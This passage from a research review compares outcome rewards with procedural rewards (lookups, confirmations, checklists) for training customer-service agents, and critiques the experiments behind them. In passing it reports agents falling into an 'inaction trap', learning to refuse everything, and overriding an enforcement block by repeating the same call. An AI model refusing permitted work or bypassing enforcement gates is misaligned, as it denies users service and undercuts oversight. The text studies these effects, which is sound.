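With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the step appears in about 4% of groups of four and 15% of groups of sixteen, so a larger group or a longer training run can help. Neither helps if $\varepsilon = 0$, nor does a larger credit, because the agent never receives it.

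One demonstration was enough to solve this task, but the hidden requirement was the same each time, so a policy with many exceptions may need more. Demonstrations of confirmation should probably also include conversations where the agent correctly acts without asking, or it may learn to ask before every action.

The task was so hard partly because the failed write looked like a success. If a gate refuses the call and reports what is missing, the agent can discover the required step. Agents in the drug-safety test got approval after each refusal. During training, such recoveries could provide the first compliant attempts to reinforce, as long as asking before the call still earned more reward than asking after a refusal.

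## Whether rewarding the procedure makes the final decision more correct

An operator may want lookups and confirmations for their own sake, for example to have a record of what a customer agreed to. Supporters of path rewards sometimes also claim that an agent trained to follow the procedure will get more decisions right. Testing this requires rewarding one agent for the result alone and another for the result and the steps, then comparing how often each reaches the right result. Several of the relevant experiments have no agent trained on the result alone.

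### Rules on the airline desk

In the most direct test, Li and Shi trained a 4-billion-parameter model on airline tasks in the style of τ-bench for 20 iterations, once with the outcome reward alone and once with each of three sets of rules.

| Reward | Examples of the rules | What happened to the training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | None | Rose from 0.09 to 0.50 |
| Generic rules | Read before writing, confirm before calling | Collapsed within a handful of iterations |
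| Procedural rules from the policy | Get the user ID and open the reservation before changing it | No collapse, but no better than outcome only |
| Semantic rules from the policy | Don't change a basic economy booking, don't use a payment method missing from the profile | Rose from 0.10 to 0.35 |

Li and Shi explain that rules can establish which changes are valid but not which valid change this customer wants. Suppose a customer has two bookings and the policy allows the agent to cancel either. The agent could identify the customer, open both records, obey every rule and still cancel the wrong booking because it misunderstood the request. A rule that forbade this mistake would have to specify which booking to cancel, which is the answer to the task.

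This seems right for lookups, but a confirmation differs because the customer knows which trip to cancel and can object if the agent names the wrong one. Requiring a "yes" can therefore bring in information about what the customer wants without the designer writing it down. The airline test provides little evidence on this, because the only confirmation rule Li and Shi describe was in the generic set, and the agent trained on that set fell into the inaction trap.

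They also say that no checkable rule on this benchmark makes finer distinctions than the outcome, and they list confirmation among the things the benchmark's reward depends on. But a confirmation rule distinguishes Run A from Run B, which get the same outcome reward, even if the rule doesn't make the final database more accurate.

The gap between 0.50 and 0.35 is also uncertain, because both figures are rewards during training, not success rates on new tasks, and Li and Shi don't report how much they varied between runs. Elsewhere in the paper, they reject per-iteration training success on a few freshly sampled tasks as too noisy to show a speed-up. One of their early theorem-proving runs seemed to show a 2.4-fold speed-up, but the result reversed when they ran the same configuration again. Their summary says that the airline rules "match" the outcome reward, which is truer of the best iterations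 than of the final ones.

The training schedule may also have differed between the rule sets. Li and Shi mention reducing the path reward early in training for the two policy-derived sets but do not mention it for the generic one. If the generic rules kept their full weight for longer, that could partly explain the collapse.

Li works for a company that sells such agents, but a commercial motive is unlikely to explain a result that goes against the paper's main argument. A more general reason for caution is that a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the researchers' direction. An independent rerun with a larger model and held-out tasks would be very useful.

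### When the steps produce the answer

Li and Shi got a better result on their chained file tasks, where the agent has to read, change and test files over several stages. They penalised the agent for overwriting a file it had never read or submitting an untested change, and gave it credit for doing the missing step. These steps help the agent finish the task, because it can't edit a file correctly without knowing what is in it.

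With the outcome reward alone, the agent learned nothing from 65% of training updates, because every attempt in the group had failed with the same reward. Adding the rule scores reduced this to 8%, and success on held-out tasks rose much sooner. But the outcome-only agent caught up near the end of training, so the rule scores mainly made learning faster.

The theorem-proving experiments had a similar result for credits that reward progress. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 90% success in an average of 4.4 iterations with the credit and 7.0 without it, and both versions ended at 100%. The credit also made training more reliable for a 30-billion-parameter model. Three of five outcome-only runs broke down with a fast optimiser, the algorithm that updates the model. With a more stable optimiser, the outcome-only runs took 19.2 iterations to reach 90%, compared with 5.4 with the credit. Rewarding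 useful steps may therefore produce a more accurate agent when training is short or unstable, even if a longer run without the credit would reach the same accuracy.

Elkoussy and Perez report large gains in accuracy from a reward that includes compliance. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 300 examples and tested it on four sets of new tasks.

| Test set | Tasks | Correct before | Correct after | Compliance before | Compliance after |
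|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained patterns, new numbers | 83 | 4.8% | 67.5% | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Trained patterns, some with extra calls | 100 | 12.0% | 46.0% | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| New patterns | 39 | 7.7% | 46.2% | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Trained patterns, new tool names | 39 | 23.1% | 61.5% | 0.65 | 0.77 |

On the new patterns, accuracy rose by 38.5 percentage points and compliance by 17.5. This is good evidence that the model learned more than a few fixed sequences of calls. But it is weak evidence that the compliance reward helped, because Elkoussy and Perez compared a trained model with an untrained one. Half of the reward was for compliance, and the rest was for correct answers and closeness to a reference log. They didn't train a model on correct answers alone for comparison.

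Such a model might have done well too. Training sampled 16 attempts per task. If attempts are independent and tasks equally hard, an agent that is right 4.8% of the time would produce at least one correct answer on about 54% of tasks, and an agent that is right 12% of the time would do so on about 87%. A reward for correct answers would therefore have had many correct attempts to reinforce. But the tasks weren't equally hard. On one pattern, the untrained model solved none of 14 tasks and the trained model solved all of them. Partial credit for following the procedure may have mattered most on patterns like that.

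On one pattern with nested loops, training reduced the model's correct answers from 6 of 7 tasks to 1, and its compliance from 0.96 to 0.56. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that the untrained model had passed almost by default, by making few calls and never running the full loop. That may explain the untrained model's high compliance, but not how it got six exact integers right. With only seven tasks, it is hard to know whether training damaged a real skill.

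These tasks favour agents that follow the procedure. Each tool does a fixed calculation, and later calls often use the numbers that earlier ones returned, so an agent that skips a call may be missing a number it needs. The tasks involve no customer, so we can't use the gains to judge whether asking a customer for confirmation helps.

### More compliance, fewer correct answers

Elkoussy and Perez enforced their rules on seven models without training them. Blocking and warning raised compliance in five of the models but had a different effect on the answers. A model could override a block by immediately repeating the identical call.

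| Model | Compliance, no enforcement | Compliance, enforced | Correct, no enforcement | Correct, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 | 0.96 | 50.8% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 | 0.87 | 55.6% | 78.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 32.5% | 30.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 82.8% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 | 0.82 | 94.4% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 43.3% | 40.3% |
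| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 | 0.90 | 98.9% | 84.2% |

Accuracy fell in five of the seven models, including three that had become more compliant. Average accuracy rose by 1.9 percentage points only because the other two models improved a lot. Elkoussy and Perez write that this kind of enforcement helps most models on both measures, but their figures don't support that for accuracy.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the clearest case. Without enforcement, it answered 94.4% of tasks correctly while passing only 15% of the checks on the overall order of its calls. One reason may be that models often make several calls at once where the procedure asks for one at a time. If the calls don't depend on each other, their order doesn't affect the answer, so enforcing it can't help much. But enforcement can do harm, since with it the model passed only 76% of the checks on exact arguments, down from 96%. The warnings may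 have distracted it, or the blocked calls may have used up some of its limited attempts.

Across 84 combinations of model and task type, compliance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.60 without enforcement. This does not show that making agents more compliant makes them more accurate, because a capable model may simply be better at both. When the researchers intervened to raise compliance, accuracy often fell. Training might not lower accuracy in the same way, since a model trained under the rules would have time to adapt.

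### Rewarding a checklist

Language-model judges let developers reward steps that are hard to express as rules. *CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaced the outcome reward with checklists. GPT-5 read each reference conversation and wrote yes/no questions for every turn. A question might be whether the agent called a particular tool with the right argument, or whether its reply included a required fact. Each question had a weight, and a smaller model answered the questions during training.

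The reward covers more than procedure. Some checklist questions concern what the agent told the user, and the instructions to GPT-5 allow different operations if they produce the same verifiable result. Still, the agent gets credit for intermediate steps, and the researchers then tested it on τ²-bench, whose score doesn't use the checklists.

| Model and training | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Average |
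|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B base model, initial imitation | 25.5% | 18.4% | 11.8% | 18.6% |
| The same, plus imitation of 8,000 harder dialogues | 23.5% | 19.5% | 12.1% | 18.4% |
| The same, plus checklist rewards on those dialogues | 27.0% | 36.4% | 16.9% | 26.8% |
| 8B reasoning model, no further training | 30.0% | 43.6% | 22.4% | 32.0% |
| The same, plus imitation of dialogues for this benchmark | 30.0% | 44.7% | 23.7% | 32.8% |
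| The same, plus checklist rewards on those dialogues | 33.0% | 54.2% | 37.0% | 41.4% |

Reinforcement learning with checklists clearly beat imitation of the same conversations. The comparison doesn't show whether checklists beat a final-state reward, because it included no model trained with one. Using a final-state reward on the main training set would have been difficult anyway, because the dialogues were synthetic and had no working tools behind them. A language model made up the tools' responses when none had been recorded.

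The gains were much larger on the retail desk than on the airline desk. With 50 airline tasks and four attempts at each, the rise from 30% to 33% is six more successes in 200 attempts. Telecom improved by 13 points over imitation even though the benchmark-specific training data didn't cover it. Since the telecom policy has no general confirmation rule, the gain probably came from better tool use or conversation, not a habit of asking for confirmation.

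The training conversations also gave the agent no way to learn that asking for confirmation lets customers correct its mistakes. As long as the agent passed the questions marked as essential, the customer's next message came from the reference conversation. If the customer said "yes" there, the agent would get that "yes" even after proposing the wrong booking, unless an essential question caught the error.

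Zhang and colleagues also varied how precisely they assigned the checklist rewards. Crediting each step separately produced the fastest improvement at first, but training collapsed early. Giving the whole conversation a single score was slower and more stable. In Li and Shi's file tasks, by contrast, scoring each action separately halved the number of episodes the agent needed. The results may differ because Li and Shi checked actions with exact rules, while Zhang and colleagues used a language-model judge, which sometimes makes mistakes. Step-by-step scoring applies each mistake directly to a particular action, whereas averaging over a conversation reduces its effect.

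Scoring turns separately can also reduce accuracy when the credited step isn't correlated with success. Li and Shi cite Modecrua and colleagues (2026), who found that simple per-turn rewards can degrade performance if they favour the wrong attempts. For example, suppose two attempts succeed with two lookups each, and two fail after five lookups each because the agent got lost. The outcome reward, divided by its standard deviation, gives the successes an advantage of +1 and the failures −1. A separate credit for every lookup, normalised in the same way, gives the successes −1 and the failures +1. If the trainer adds the two with equal weight, they cancel out, so the agent learns nothing from this group of attempts.

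### Finding the steps behind a success

A developer can give credit to individual steps without paying for procedure at all. In *VICT*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the original outcome reward but change how much of the credit or blame each action receives. They break the program that scores the result into its separate checks, such as whether the agent booked the right route and stayed within budget. They then use the log to find actions that changed or revealed something one of those checks depends on. The final advantage of the action at step $t$ in attempt $i$ is

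$$A_{i,t} = A_i + \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}(V_{i,t}, -c, c).$$

Here $A_i$ is the usual group-relative advantage, $V_{i,t}$ is the extra credit or blame the method can trace to that action, and $\lambda$ controls its strength. Clipping keeps the correction between $-c$ and $c$. If the evidence is incomplete or ambiguous, the correction is zero and the action keeps its advantage $A_i$.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised success on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, from 72.8% under GRPO to 91.0%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, success rose from 56.8% to 81.7%. The method changes only how training distributes credit, so these results are better evidence that more precise credit can improve decisions than the checklist results are. The researchers also tested rewarding every satisfied check and report that this alone doesn't explain the gain.

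They describe their τ-bench evidence, which comes from a different base model and protocol, as only suggestive. Even a strong result there would better support crediting useful lookups than crediting confirmations. In the cancellation example, the method could assign more of the blame for Run C's failure to the call that cancelled the wrong booking than to the earlier lookups. But it would have no basis for favouring Run A over Run B, because a scorer that checks only the database can't tell whether the customer said "yes".

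### What a lookup or a "yes" can add

One explanation fits most of these results. A lookup improves the decision when the right decision depends on what the lookup returns. A confirmation improves it when the agent may have misunderstood the request and the customer will correct the mistake. When neither condition holds, rewarding the step can make the agent follow the procedure more often without making its decisions more accurate.

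The possible gain from a lookup depends on the mix of requests. Suppose a share $e$ of cancellation requests are eligible, and the customer's messages give no clue which ones. An agent that never opens the record does best by always cancelling or always refusing, which makes it right in a share $\max(e, 1-e)$ of cases. If an agent that reads the record decides correctly with probability $k$, the lookup raises accuracy by

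$$k - \max(e, 1-e).$$

With $k = 0.95$, the gain is 35 percentage points when 60% of requests are eligible, but only 5 points when 90% are. The lookup would therefore seem nearly useless in a training set where almost all bookings are eligible.

For a confirmation, let $p$ again be the probability that the agent's planned write is right and $q$ the share of wrong proposals that the customer corrects. If asking spoils a correct write with probability $h$, for instance because a simulated customer ends the conversation too soon, the change in accuracy is

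$$q(1-p) - hp.$$

| Agent's plan is right ($p$) | Customer corrects mistakes ($q$) | Asking spoils a right write ($h$) | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 2% | +14.4 points |
| 95% | 50% | 2% | +0.6 points |
| 95% | 10% | 2% | −1.4 points |

These figures are illustrative, but they show why researchers could run sensible experiments and reach opposite conclusions.

A reward improves accuracy only if it also changes what the agent does in cases where the step would help. Adding the lookups that *PolicyGuide* found missing from successful runs might prevent future mistakes, but it couldn't have improved the results of those runs, which were already correct. To estimate the gain in accuracy, a researcher would need to examine failed runs and count how many would have succeeded if the agent had made the lookup or asked for the confirmation it skipped.

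The tests outside training mostly fit the explanation. In Palumbo and colleagues' drug-safety trials, requiring the supervisor's approval didn't change accuracy, since the approval gave the agents no information about the answer. On the airline desk, where the same researchers' monitor could block ineligible changes, average success rose. DeepSeek-V4-Pro became less accurate under enforcement, which also fits, since it was usually right without following the required order.

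Li and Shi's airline experiment fits this explanation less well. The policy-derived rules required lookups that matter to the decision, and the semantic rules penalised changes that were bound to fail. Perhaps they didn't help because the outcome reward already penalised the same mistakes. But the agent started with an average reward of about 0.1, so many groups probably contained no successes, and a path reward should be most useful in those groups. Instead, the agent trained with the semantic rules finished behind the one trained on outcomes alone. Noise or a badly chosen penalty could explain this, but the result counts against a simple version of the explanation.

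Less evidence supports rewarding confirmations than rewarding lookups. The best evidence from training is still NJFun, the telephone guide that learned from task success when to confirm. The checklist experiment can't test the idea with text agents because its customer messages were fixed in advance, and the airline experiment can't because of the inaction trap.

### An experiment with four training rewards

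A direct test would train four copies of the same model on the same tasks with the same final-state reward. The first copy would receive only that reward. The second would also receive credit for opening the right record before deciding, the third for making a write that matches what the customer agreed to, and the fourth for both. Each credit could be paired with a penalty for skipping the step, as long as every copy that receives the credit also receives the penalty.

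The test tasks should separate the situations in which the explanation predicts different results.

| Test tasks | Expected effect of the lookup credit on accuracy | Expected effect of the confirmation credit on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the record shows whether the policy allows the change | Higher | Little change |
| The request is easy to misread, and the customer reads the proposal | Little change | Higher |
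| The request is easy to misread, and the customer approves anything | Little change | No gain, perhaps a small loss |
| The agent is nearly always right already | Little change | Little change |

Two results of this test would count against the explanation. If the lookup credit helped just as much with misread requests, the agent might be learning to be more careful in general. If neither credit raised accuracy even on the tasks designed to favour it, the agent would probably be learning the useful steps from the final-state reward alone.

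Researchers should report decision accuracy and compliance separately. Accuracy is the share of new tasks in which the agent makes the right change or correctly makes none. Compliance is the share of writes that followed the required lookup, with a separate figure for those that followed a real "yes" from the customer. A single combined score could rise because the agent asked more often, even if it cancelled the wrong booking as often as before. Splitting accuracy between requests that the policy allows and requests that it forbids would also expose an agent that had learned to refuse everything.

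Training the copy with both credits would show whether the steps help each other. An agent that has opened the booking can describe the flight's date and destination, which gives the customer a better chance of spotting a mistake. Let $a_0$ be the accuracy with the final-state reward alone, $a_L$ with the lookup credit, $a_C$ with the confirmation credit and $a_{LC}$ with both. The extra gain from combining them is

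$$a_{LC} - a_L - a_C + a_0.$$

If accuracy were 60% with neither credit, 66% with only the first, 63% with only the second, and 72% with both, the credits would add 6 and 3 points separately but 12 together, which is 3 points more than the sum of their separate effects.

The researchers should measure accuracy at several points during training, because the results on the file tasks suggest that a credit may speed up learning without raising the final level. They would also need to train each version several times. In Li and Shi's shell-command experiment, task success had a standard deviation of roughly 7 percentage points between runs. If customer-service training varied as much, an estimate of one credit's average effect from five runs of each version would be uncertain by about 6 or 7 points either way. The extra gain from combining the credits would be uncertain by about twice that, so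 five runs would be far too few to detect the 3-point gain in the example.
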